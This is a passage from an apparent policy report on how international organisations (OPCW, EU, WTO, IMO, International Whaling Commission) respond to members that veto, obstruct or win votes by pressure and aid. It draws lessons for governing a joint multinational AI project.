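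Russia's failure to win a seat was a milder penalty than suspension, because Russia kept its vote in the Conference and could stand again every year. It was also far easier to impose, since states could vote for another candidate without an investigation, a deadline or a two-thirds vote on guilt. Ukraine's foreign minister justified the result by saying that a country that uses banned chemicals as weapons cannot oversee the treaty, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* also mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so at least some states were punishing conduct outside the OPCW too.

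Russia's envoys complain that EU and NATO members are interfering in a choice that belongs to the region. The Convention gives this complaint some basis. It reserves five seats for eastern Europe, says that countries of the region should designate the holders, and expects one seat to go as a rule to the country with the most significant chemical industry there. Russia presumably considers itself that country. Its deputy envoy warned that any member could now demand a vote against a regional nominee it dislikes, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026). However, someone had to choose among the candidates because eastern Europe had more of them than seats.

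Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, also objected that countries with shared military commitments would hold more than a third of the Council's seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). If so, they have at least 14 of the 41 seats and can block any substantive decision by voting together. They would still need other members' votes to pass one, so this falls short of capture. But repeatedly excluding one side could gradually give the other control, even if each election looks justified. An AI scheme could reduce this risk by linking the loss of a seat to a finding of fact, as the OPCW did with Syria.

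### What suspension achieved

The suspension removed one vote of 193, which would not have changed the result of any vote in the table. Barring Syria from office protected the organisation more, because Syria could otherwise have sought a seat on the Council that supervised the inspectors, or chaired a body that dealt with its own case. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, said the members had reaffirmed that using chemical weapons was the most serious breach of the Convention (Daily Sabah, 2021).

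Even after the suspension, Assad's government never completed the measures the Council had requested. The Council's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2025) records more than 11 years of obstruction, which continued until rebels overthrew Assad.

Losing its vote in The Hague mattered little to Syria's government, which was fighting to survive and considered its chemical weapons useful. A state that gains more from cheating than from membership will not be deterred by losing some of its privileges. The founders of a joint AI project could threaten to withhold something more valuable, such as access to the shared system or its computer chips. They would still need a way to protect themselves from a member that cheated anyway.

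### Syria after Assad

Syria remained bound by the treaty after the change of government. The new authorities received Arias in February 2025 and let inspectors visit suspected sites from March. In June 2026, after inspectors found hidden munitions, the authorities amended Assad's declaration to add another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

In 2021, members promised to restore Syria's rights once it completed every measure the Council had requested. They did not foresee that a new government would inherit incomplete records and damaged sites. Syria could therefore cooperate fully and still fail to meet the condition for years. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that 19 of 26 open questions about the original declaration remained unresolved at the end of June 2026.

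In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference changed the condition for restoring Syria's rights. It authorised the Executive Council to restore them "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, adopting a decision that Qatar had proposed and 66 other states had co-sponsored (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026).

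Restoring Syria's rights before it had accounted for all its weapons gave up some leverage. But its obligations and the inspections continued, and withholding the rights would have treated a cooperative government like an obstructive one. A better rule would have distinguished from the start between giving inspectors full access, which a government can do immediately, and accounting for every old weapon, which it may never manage.

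It is hard to know how much the prospect of regaining a vote influenced the new government, which also wanted better relations with the West. AP (2026) reported that, a day before the decision, the United States announced it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The change of rulers explains much more of Syria's change in behavior than the suspension does.

In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. By October, Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 documents and was holding 18 suspects for trial. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that Syria's UN ambassador complained that Israeli attacks had repeatedly interrupted the work. In early November, inspectors identified more equipment probably linked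 to the weapons programme, the state news agency SANA reported.

A budget shortfall may now disrupt the OPCW's deployments to Syria. The organisation is missing about €20 million, a quarter of its 2026 budget, and its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, has ordered a partial pause in operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, said that by October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it has paid nothing since, the unpaid remainder makes up about two thirds of the shortfall.

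The United States praised the work in Syria at the Security Council in September, so it probably isn't withholding the money to protect hidden weapons. But a large contributor can halt inspections without a vote by withholding money. The Convention suspends a member's vote when its debts reach two full years of contributions, which is too slow to help inspectors who run out of money within a year.

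## Hungary in the EU and the United States in the WTO: getting round a repeated veto

The OPCW could suspend Syria's vote because two thirds of the votes cast were enough. The European Union can suspend a member's vote only if all the other governments agree that it has broken the EU's basic rules, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) has no such penalty for blocking decisions. When Hungary kept vetoing EU decisions on Ukraine and the United States kept blocking the appointment of WTO judges, the other members looked for ways round the vetoes. Hungary's partners often found one, because they needed little from Hungary beyond its consent. The other WTO members set up a substitute court, but it has no power over the United States, the world's largest importer.

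### Where one EU government can stop the rest

National ministers make EU laws in the Council of the EU, usually together with the European Parliament. They pass about 80% of those laws by qualified majority, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. This requires the support of 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

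A group of governments can block a proposal if it has at least four members and represents more than 35% of the EU's population. Without the four-member minimum, Germany, France and Italy could block any law together, since they have almost half the EU's people. Hungary has about 2%, and Hungary and Slovakia together about 3%, so they need many allies to block anything under this rule.

The EU still requires unanimity in some sensitive areas, including sanctions, the admission of new members, taxation and the seven-year budget. Russia's war against Ukraine involves most of these. Sanctions also lapse unless all 27 governments renew them every six months, so a single government can end them by refusing. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, could ask for a concession at every renewal.

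### Oil in exchange for a loan

*Linkage* means making consent to one decision depend on a concession about another. It can help everyone, for instance when a government accepts a decision that harms its interests in return for help with a matter it cares about more. But a member with a veto can also withhold consent to a decision that does it no harm in order to get whatever it wants at the time.

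In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the financial markets to lend to Ukraine (European Council, *Conclusions*, 2025). The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia agreed not to stop the others in return for not having to pay anything, according to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026).

On 27 January 2026, oil stopped flowing through the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian crude across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine blamed Russian drone strikes, while Orbán accused Ukraine of deliberately delaying the repairs. In February, Hungary announced that it would block the loan until the oil returned (Spike, 2026, *Hungary says it will block the EU's $106 billion loan to Ukraine*). It also refused to approve a new package of sanctions against Russia.

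The loan would have cost Hungary nothing, but Hungary vetoed it to put pressure on Ukraine, which badly needed the money. Hungary did have a real interest in the oil, because it still depended on Russian supplies. Péter Szijjártó, the foreign minister, objected to buying oil elsewhere "even if it costs us a lot of money", according to Arab News. That suggests Hungary had other suppliers but did not want to pay their prices. Orbán also faced an election on 12 April and had campaigned against Ukraine for years.

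The other governments' best argument was that Hungary had broken its word. According to The Washington Times (2026), Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that going back on the December deal was against the EU treaties. The treaties require members to cooperate sincerely. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, called Hungary's conduct "completely unacceptable" (Ukrainska Pravda, *EU leaders condemn Orbán's "unacceptable" blocking of €90bn for Ukraine*, 2026). But neither had a quick remedy, since a court case would probably have taken longer than Ukraine could wait.

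Orbán lost the election in a landslide. On 23 April, oil reached Hungary again, and the EU approved both the loan and the sanctions. The timing makes it hard to say whether the oil or the election mattered more. Slovakia also stopped opposing the sanctions, although its government had not changed, so the oil probably mattered. Slovakia may also have been reluctant to block alone. Hungary had received what it asked for, so the episode is unlikely to deter the next government that considers linkage.

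### Withholding money

The EU can withhold money from a member without that member's consent. Under a 2020 regulation, the Council can vote by qualified majority to suspend payments if corruption or weak courts put the EU's budget at risk. In December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, held back larger sums under other rules until Hungary made its courts more independent.

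These measures were meant to protect the budget and the courts, but they soon became part of the bargaining over Hungary's vetoes. The Commission had proposed suspending €7.5 billion. Governments settled on the lower figure in a deal in which Hungary stopped blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies.

On 13 December 2023, the Commission released up to €10.2 billion, saying that Hungary had carried out the required court reforms. The next day, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. His absence let the decision pass by consensus. The Commission denied trading the money for his cooperation, but the European Parliament sued it over the release.

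Withholding money gave the EU something to offer Hungary, but it also gave Hungary a reason to veto decisions it might otherwise have let pass. An AI scheme that withholds computing time or funds from a member could have the same problem. Having an independent body decide when the member has met the conditions would help, because the member could not then trade its vote for the withheld benefits.

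### Article 7 and the target's friends

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows governments to suspend a member's vote for violating the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. Using a veto is not a violation in itself. The member concerned has no vote at any of the three stages:

1. Four fifths of the other governments, or 21 of 26, find a clear risk of a serious breach.
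2. All the other national leaders find that a serious and persistent breach exists.
3. A qualified majority of the other governments suspends some of the member's rights, which can include its vote.

The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. The vote reached the required two-thirds majority only because Parliament did not count abstentions. Hungary challenged the count in the EU's highest court and lost. Governments held hearings for years without voting even on the first stage.

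They had little reason to hurry, because one ally could block the procedure against Hungary at the second stage. The Commission had started the same procedure against Poland in 2017, and the two governments promised to protect each other. Poland changed its government in 2023, but by then Robert Fico had returned to power in Slovakia, and he said he would oppose punishing Hungary in this way.

In the five-country model, a rule like this stops one saboteur but not two. Syria had 15 votes on its side at the OPCW and still lost its rights. A four-fifths rule for the second stage of Article 7 would also have prevented a lone ally from blocking the decision. But changing the treaty requires the consent of every member, including the governments most likely to need protection.

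### Acting as a smaller group

EU leaders normally adopt summit conclusions by consensus, but when Hungary refused, the others could at least publish their position without it. According to European Pravda's *Hungary and Slovakia refuse to sign EU summit conclusions on Ukraine* (2025), Hungary signed none of the 2025 conclusions on Ukraine, and Slovakia also refused in December. The texts therefore appeared in the name of 26 leaders, and later 25.

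Issuing statements without Hungary was better than weakening the wording until Hungary accepted it, as the majority did for Russia in the autonomous weapons talks. But a statement cannot replace a legal decision. In March 2026, 25 leaders called for Ukraine's membership negotiations to open "without delay" and expected the first part of the loan to be paid by early April (European Council, 2026). Hungary was blocking both steps, and both happened later than the leaders had wanted.

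*Enhanced cooperation* lets a group of at least nine EU members use the EU's institutions to make rules for themselves. On 24 February 2026, 24 governments used it to adopt the Ukraine loan without the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia. But they wanted the EU's common budget to guarantee the loan, and all 27 governments had to approve the necessary amendment to the seven-year budget. Eunews reported that Hungary blocked the amendment until the week of 20 April.

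The 24 governments could have guaranteed the loan themselves, but this would probably have been slower and more expensive. If the founders of a joint AI project want to let some members go ahead without the others, they should also give those members a way to pay for it that the others can't block.

### A freeze that no longer expires

In 2022 the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. The freeze was part of the sanctions, so any one government could have ended it by vetoing its renewal. On 12 December 2025, the Council moved the freeze to a different legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains that the provision lets governments respond to economic emergencies by qualified majority and without the European Parliament.

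Under the new rule, the assets stay frozen until a qualified majority decides to release them, so Hungary can no longer demand concessions every six months in return for its consent. The rule also protects the freeze against outside pressure on a single government. According to Euronews (2025), Europeans feared that the United States might try to take control of the money and use it in a peace settlement with Russia. Other sanctions still need unanimous renewal.

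To use Article 122, the Council of the EU had to present the freeze as economic policy. It argued in *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) that Russia would use the money to prolong its war and carry out more sabotage in Europe, which would damage European economies and force governments to spend more on defence, refugees and aid to Ukraine. The Council called the measure temporary, but the assets stay frozen until Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer threatens serious economic harm.

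*From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that using Article 122 for the freeze breaches the treaties, because the freeze mainly serves foreign policy, where governments need unanimity. The objection is fairly strong, since almost any foreign policy decision during a war affects the economy, and the Council's argument could therefore justify avoiding many other vetoes. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the freeze but reportedly said it should not set a precedent. Three days after the decision, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested using Article 122 again to lend the frozen money to Ukraine.

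Kreilinger also warned that governments might react to losing one veto by using their remaining vetoes more often. Hungary blocked the loan and the sanctions about ten weeks later, but it gave the pipeline as its reason, so this only weakly supports his prediction.

EU leaders did not follow Merz's suggestion because Belgium objected. Most of the frozen assets are at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels, and Belgium feared having to compensate Russia if the loan turned out to be illegal. Merz believed a qualified majority was enough, so the others might have been able to outvote Belgium. Instead they decided to borrow the money on the markets, which Belgium supported. Much like the honest rival in the five-country model, Belgium faced a real loss from the original plan and accepted an alternative. It also controlled the assets, so the others could not easily have gone ahead without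 its help.

### What changed after Orbán

Péter Magyar, who succeeded Orbán, lifted several of Hungary's vetoes within months. One had held up about €6.6 billion for EU countries that had sent weapons to Ukraine, according to InfoCom. Hungary also let Ukraine's membership negotiations begin. The EU divides the negotiations into six clusters of subjects. It opened one in June, one in July and two more in October, according to UNIAN's *Hungary Is Ready to Lift Its Veto on Ukraine's EU Accession*.

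In September 2025, EU officials had still found no legal way round Hungary's veto on Ukraine's accession negotiations, according to UNN's *Negotiations on Ukraine's accession to the EU could start in spring 2026*, so they decided to finish the technical work in advance and start the negotiations soon after Orbán's departure. The plan worked, but it depended on an election that Orbán could lose. Waiting is less likely to work when any government of the country would defend the interest behind the veto.

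Hungary still made demands under Magyar. Jarábik (2026), in *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?*, attributed the breakthrough in June to a compromise over the rights of the Hungarian minority in Ukraine. In October the two countries reached a further agreement on minority rights, which Ukraine's parliament approved. Since two rival governments made similar demands, minority rights were probably a real Hungarian concern as well as a useful excuse for Orbán.

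Even then, Hungary delayed the last two clusters without giving a clear reason. Diplomats told The Kyiv Independent that Magyar's government did not want to look too soft on Ukraine (*Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids*). EU ambassadors approved a first step towards opening the two clusters on 20 November 2026, according to UA.News (*Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations*, 2026). Governments must still agree unanimously on a negotiating position before the formal opening, which may happen in December. UNIAN counts more than 100 later points at which any member could use its veto.

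### How the United States disabled the WTO's appeals court

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts decides the case. Until 2019, the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms. Three of them heard each appeal. If the loser did not comply with the final ruling, the winner could get permission to impose retaliatory tariffs.

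A single country cannot veto most steps in the WTO dispute process. A request for a panel or a panel's ruling goes through unless every member, including the country that benefits from it, agrees to stop it. The accused country can delay a panel only once. Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs, and that it cannot block the request again on 17 December.

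But the founders left each member a veto over appointments. Members choose the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so one objection can keep a seat empty. The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016 and began blocking all appointments the following year. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving the Appellate Body with too few members to hear an appeal. The blockade has lasted through Democratic and Republican administrations. McLoone (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, reported that the United States blocked the selection of judges for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026.

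American officials said the judges had exceeded their authority. They complained that the judges missed a 90-day deadline for rulings, stayed on cases after their terms ended, ruled on questions they didn't need to decide to settle a dispute, and treated their own earlier decisions as binding. Above all, they objected to rulings that limited American duties on unfairly cheap imports.

One dispute concerned *zeroing*, a way of calculating how far a company undercuts its home price when it sells abroad. Suppose a product costs $100 at home, and the company exports one unit for $90 and another for $110. The average export price equals the home price. With zeroing, officials count the first sale as $10 too cheap and the second as zero, so the average undercut becomes $5 and they can impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, while the United States argued that it had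 never agreed to give up the practice. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted one form of zeroing despite those rulings, so the American argument had some merit.

In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have enforced the 90-day deadline, limited what judges could rule on and confirmed that their decisions were not binding precedents. The United States rejected the draft, saying that members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules. It did not list the changes that would make it lift the blockade. This suggests that the United States wanted to get rid of the court rather than improve it. But it hardly concealed its hostility, so the blockade was not clearly in bad faith.

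The other members had no good remedy within the WTO. Changing the dispute rules also requires consensus, so the United States could have blocked any attempt to remove its veto over appointments. Some lawyers proposed filling the seats by majority vote, because the WTO's founding agreement generally allows voting when consensus fails. The members never tried this, probably because they feared that the United States would ignore the new judges or leave. Many governments also value the consensus rule because it protects them too.

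The blockade of appointments also lets countries avoid rulings against them. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can file an appeal that nobody will hear. Trade lawyers call this *appealing into the void*. Members had done it 25 times by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States did so in 2023 after losing cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs. Other members have done the same, including Indonesia after it lost a case over its ban on nickel ore exports.

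### A substitute court for those who want one

The dispute rules also allow two countries to settle a case by arbitration if both agree. In 2020 a group of members used this provision to create a replacement for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which the political scientist Pelc calls an "institutional workaround". They promised in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators from a standing pool and to accept the result. They did not need American consent because they relied on an existing article.

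China and the EU were among the arrangement's founders, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India stayed out, according to Zhou's *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*. Japan and the United Kingdom have since joined. In October 2025, the arrangement had 58 members that accounted for 59.5% of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova later brought the total to 61 of the WTO's 166 members. The count includes the EU itself and each of its 27 member states.

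The MPIA applies only when both sides of a dispute belong to it, so the 59.5% figure overstates its coverage. If countries traded with one another at random, members would be on both sides of about 35% of world trade (0.595 × 0.595). Real trade is not random, so this is a rough estimate, but the true share is probably well below 59.5%.

By March 2026, MPIA arbitrators had decided two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The first concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from three EU countries. In the second, the EU challenged Chinese court orders that discouraged patent owners from suing in other countries. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, said the number of appeals was a poor measure of success, because members had also promised not to appeal into the void. She has a point, since a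 country that expects a binding result has more reason to settle early. But governments that chose to join may already have been more willing than others to obey rulings.

In late October 2026, Okonjo-Iweala called it a "myth" that the dispute system was not functioning, and urged Indonesia to join the MPIA. According to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), members have brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working. That is about eight a year, down from an average of roughly 24. The system still works for countries that want to settle their disputes, but many governments seem to have decided that a case is not worth bringing.

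### When the others can do without the blocker

Brazil belongs to the MPIA, but this does not help it in its dispute with the United States. The new American tariffs affect about $9.3 billion of Brazilian exports a year, or 23% of what Brazil sells to the United States, according to Exame. A panel will probably hear the case, but if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal into the void. Brazil could still retaliate without the WTO's authorisation, but the United States would be free to treat this as a new attack.

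Hungary had much less to withhold than the United States. The other EU governments did not need its money for the Ukraine loan or its help to keep Russia's assets frozen. They needed its consent only because the EU's rules required it, so they could often get round its veto by using a different rule. The WTO's members also found a different rule, but no rule gives them access to the American market. The United States has filed 124 complaints at the WTO, more than any other member, so it once valued the system too, but it now has a good alternative. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in April 2026 that his country was setting its own course on trade, according to RTTNews' *WTO Is Ineffective And Dysfunctional, Says USTR* (2026).

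The five countries with a shared AI system could face either situation. If the fifth country only contributes money, the other four can replace it and restrict the system without that country. If it makes the chips or hosts the data centre, they need its cooperation as well as its vote. An agreement to limit dangerous systems would depend even more on the countries able to build them. The MPIA's members at least get binding rulings in disputes with one another, but an AI agreement that leaves out a leading developer may not protect its members from the most dangerous system.

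The United States still wants some things from the WTO. With 24 other sponsors, it proposed a permanent ban on customs duties for digital products such as software and films. Members could not reach consensus in March 2026, and a temporary ban dating from 1998 expired. By May, 60 members had agreed on a ban among themselves, according to Mail & Guardian. WTO members could offer the United States a permanent ban covering the whole membership if Washington allowed new appointments to the Appellate Body. But some developing countries want to keep the right to collect these duties, and any one of them could block the deal.

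## Shipping emissions and whaling: votes won by pressure and payment

The United States can also use access to its market to win votes in a body where it has no veto. In October 2025 it threatened countries that supported a climate plan for shipping. A narrow majority, including several governments that had backed the plan six months earlier, then voted to postpone it. Critics have long accused Japan of buying votes at the International Whaling Commission with aid.

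### A majority for a carbon price

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. In 2023 its members agreed unanimously that international shipping should reach net-zero emissions by about 2050. To enforce this goal they drafted the Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships.

Under the framework described by Gabbatiss (2025) in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, ships would have to cut the emissions from each unit of energy they use, with an easy and a hard target each year. In 2028 the easy target would be a 4% cut and the hard one 17%, and in 2035 they would be 30% and 43%. Shipowners would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions by which they missed the easy target, and $100 for each tonne between the two targets. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected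 this to raise $11–12 billion a year for a fund that would reward clean fuels and help poorer countries.

The framework was already a compromise. More than 60 countries had wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions, and a Swiss trade association thought they could probably have won a vote on it. They gave up the levy to gain broader support, and China and Brazil, which had opposed it, accepted the framework. Saudi Arabia rejected it, called a vote in April 2025 and lost by 63 to 16. Gabbatiss counted 25 abstentions and Argus Media counted 24. Those abstaining included Pacific islands that wanted a stronger plan. The American delegation had walked out earlier in the week.

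### Threats before the second vote

The members still had to adopt the framework formally, by a two-thirds majority, at a special session in October. In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, warned other governments not to support it. Their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* said the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework passed.

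Shortly before the session, the administration listed possible penalties. According to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*, they included sanctions on individual officials, visa restrictions for ships' crews and extra port fees for ships from countries that supported the framework. The United States might also block ships registered in certain countries.

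Diplomats said that American officials went further in private. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine of them for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. The diplomats said American officials had told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be able to go ashore in American ports, and had told Caribbean diplomats that the United States might ban them from entering. European officials gave similar accounts in *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025). One said that negotiators had to go to the US embassy in London, where they were told that their relatives could lose their visas.

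The State Department called the accusations of intimidation false, and the diplomats all spoke anonymously. But the administration acknowledged that it had derailed the deal and had warned supporters about visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Even if the diplomats exaggerated their accounts, the public threats would have been enough to frighten a small country that depends on American trade.

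Threats also have a practical advantage over bribes, because a state has to pay when a bribe works but has to carry out a threat only if the other side resists. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries. Paying that many countries for their votes would have been much more expensive.

### Why a delay was easier to win

The United States first tried to change how the framework would take effect. Under the planned procedure, governments that said nothing after its adoption would count as accepting it. Opponents wanted to require explicit acceptance from each government, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships. A government could then have kept the framework from applying to it by doing nothing.

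Under the planned procedure, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could overturn a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register close to half of that tonnage, so they could nearly do this alone. The Financial Times reported threats that could hurt all three, according to Blueconomy's *Shipping, l'Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi*.

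On Friday 17 October, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year. According to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, the IMO's lawyers said that a procedural motion had to be voted on first. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Brazil had argued that postponing the framework amounted to rejecting it, because all its dates would need revising.

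China, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay. The Bahamas also changed its position, while Antigua and Barbuda abstained, according to the BBC's *Landmark deal to cut global shipping emissions in tatters after US pressure*. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, broke with most of the EU by abstaining. The *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* by Herbert, an American ship design firm, also lists India, Liberia, Malta, New Zealand, Panama, the Philippines and South Korea among earlier supporters that backed the delay or abstained. It includes Malaysia and Thailand too, but Argus Media recorded both as opponents of the framework in April.

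American pressure doesn't explain all of these changes. Some delegations told the session they did not want to adopt a carbon price while the rules for certifying fuels and rewarding clean ships were unfinished. Ralph Gonsalves, then prime minister of St Vincent and the Grenadines, said higher shipping costs could destabilise small economies that depend on imports, according to St Lucia Times. The UCL researchers considered American and Saudi pressure central but found the full shift hard to explain, according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*.

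However, the motion would have failed if four of its 57 supporters had voted against it. A delegate from the island states told the BBC that the Trump administration had put heavy pressure on countries that rely on American trade. That pressure therefore probably decided the result, even if most of the 57 had other reasons for their votes.

This comes closer to capture than Russia's 79 to 57 victory on AI in the General Assembly, because there is direct testimony that governments voted under threat. The United States openly said what it wanted and what it would do to get it, so it did not act in bad faith.

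### The case against the framework

The American and Saudi objections deserve an answer despite the methods used to press them. Rubio and colleagues called the framework a global carbon tax that an unaccountable UN organisation would impose on Americans. They said it favoured China, required expensive fuels that were not available on a global scale, and ruled out liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American companies are strong.

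Saudi Arabia argued that the framework would raise food prices, slow economic growth and hurt developing countries most (Lloyd's List, *Saudi Arabia challenges legality, trade cost of IMO green framework*). It also said MARPOL does not give the IMO the power to raise and spend money. Eight oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, considered the targets too steep (Lloyd's List, *IMO oil-exporting bloc makes its case for scrapping carbon tax*).

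The concern about costs is legitimate. UN Trade and Development, which studied the options for the IMO, found that each would raise shipping costs and somewhat reduce global economic output. Its study left out the benefits of slowing climate change, however, and the Saudi estimates also left out the cost of doing nothing. The agency expected the smallest loss from a high levy whose proceeds went to poor and island countries, an option Saudi Arabia had also opposed.

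The objection about accountability also has some merit, because governments had not settled how they would run the fund. The claim about gas and biofuels is weaker. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said the framework excluded no fuel, and environmental groups complained that it left too much room for both.

Oil exporters also have an interest in keeping ships running on oil, and the framework's fund offered them little for the sales they would lose. Compensating them might have been expensive, and many supporters would have objected to paying countries for selling less oil. But giving up the levy instead weakened the plan without winning Saudi Arabia's vote.

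### A second year without a vote

Opposition to the framework continued in 2026. In March, Saudi Arabia, Russia and six other countries proposed an alternative without any fixed carbon price, according to ENGINE's *Algeria-led proposal resists IMO carbon pricing* (2026). Argentina, Liberia and Panama wanted to drop the fund. S&P Global reported that Japan, which had voted yes in April 2025, suggested removing the compulsory payments or changing the targets. The United States wanted the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*.

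Most of the more than 100 country representatives who spoke at the spring meeting still preferred the existing framework, according to one analysis reported in Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*. American pressure also seemed less effective than in 2025. The framework remained largely intact after another round of talks in September, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026).

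The IMO had reserved 4 December to resume the special session and possibly vote. On 30 November it extended its environment committee's regular meeting into that day instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The members then postponed adoption of the Net-Zero Framework until October 2027. They may replace it with a weaker plan, which they would first have to approve in April, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that negotiators have reopened the fuel targets and the payment system, and that the rules are now unlikely to apply before 2029.

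Dominguez urged governments to seek an agreement they could all accept and avoid another confrontation. Requiring everyone's agreement gives the United States and Saudi Arabia something close to a veto, which the rules deny them. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warned that countries might make the plan less ambitious to reach consensus. Supporters may simply have feared losing a vote, but a defeat would at least have shown them how many more votes they needed.

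### Japan and the whaling vote

Unlike the United States, Japan wanted to overturn an existing rule, and it needed far more votes to do so.

Under the whaling convention of 1946, any country can join the International Whaling Commission and receive one vote, even if it has no coast. Changing the rules on catches takes three quarters of the votes cast for or against, while most other decisions need a simple majority. In 1982 the members voted to suspend commercial whaling. A member that objects in time is not bound by such a change. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened Japanese fishing rights in American waters.

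| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982: suspend commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| 2006: declare the suspension no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| 2018: Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 2 | 51 |

From the 1990s, a growing number of Caribbean, Pacific and West African countries joined the International Whaling Commission and voted with Japan. Many of them had received Japanese aid, including money for fishing ports. In 2000 Atherton Martin, Dominica's fisheries minister, resigned in protest at his government's support for Japan, which he attributed to pressure over aid. A year later Lester Bird, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, said openly that Japanese assistance was part of the reason for his country's support. Masayuki Komatsu, a Japanese fisheries official, described aid as one of Japan's main tools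 for winning support.

Japan's government denied buying votes and pointed out that it also gave aid to countries that opposed whaling. Its partners said they believed in the sustainable use of the sea. Supporters of whaling also accuse environmental groups of recruiting small countries before the 1982 vote and paying their fees.

In 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, Japan's side won a declaration by a single vote. The declaration had no effect on whaling, because lifting the suspension would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast. After its defeat in 2018, Japan announced that it would leave the commission. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

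### What the studies of aid can prove

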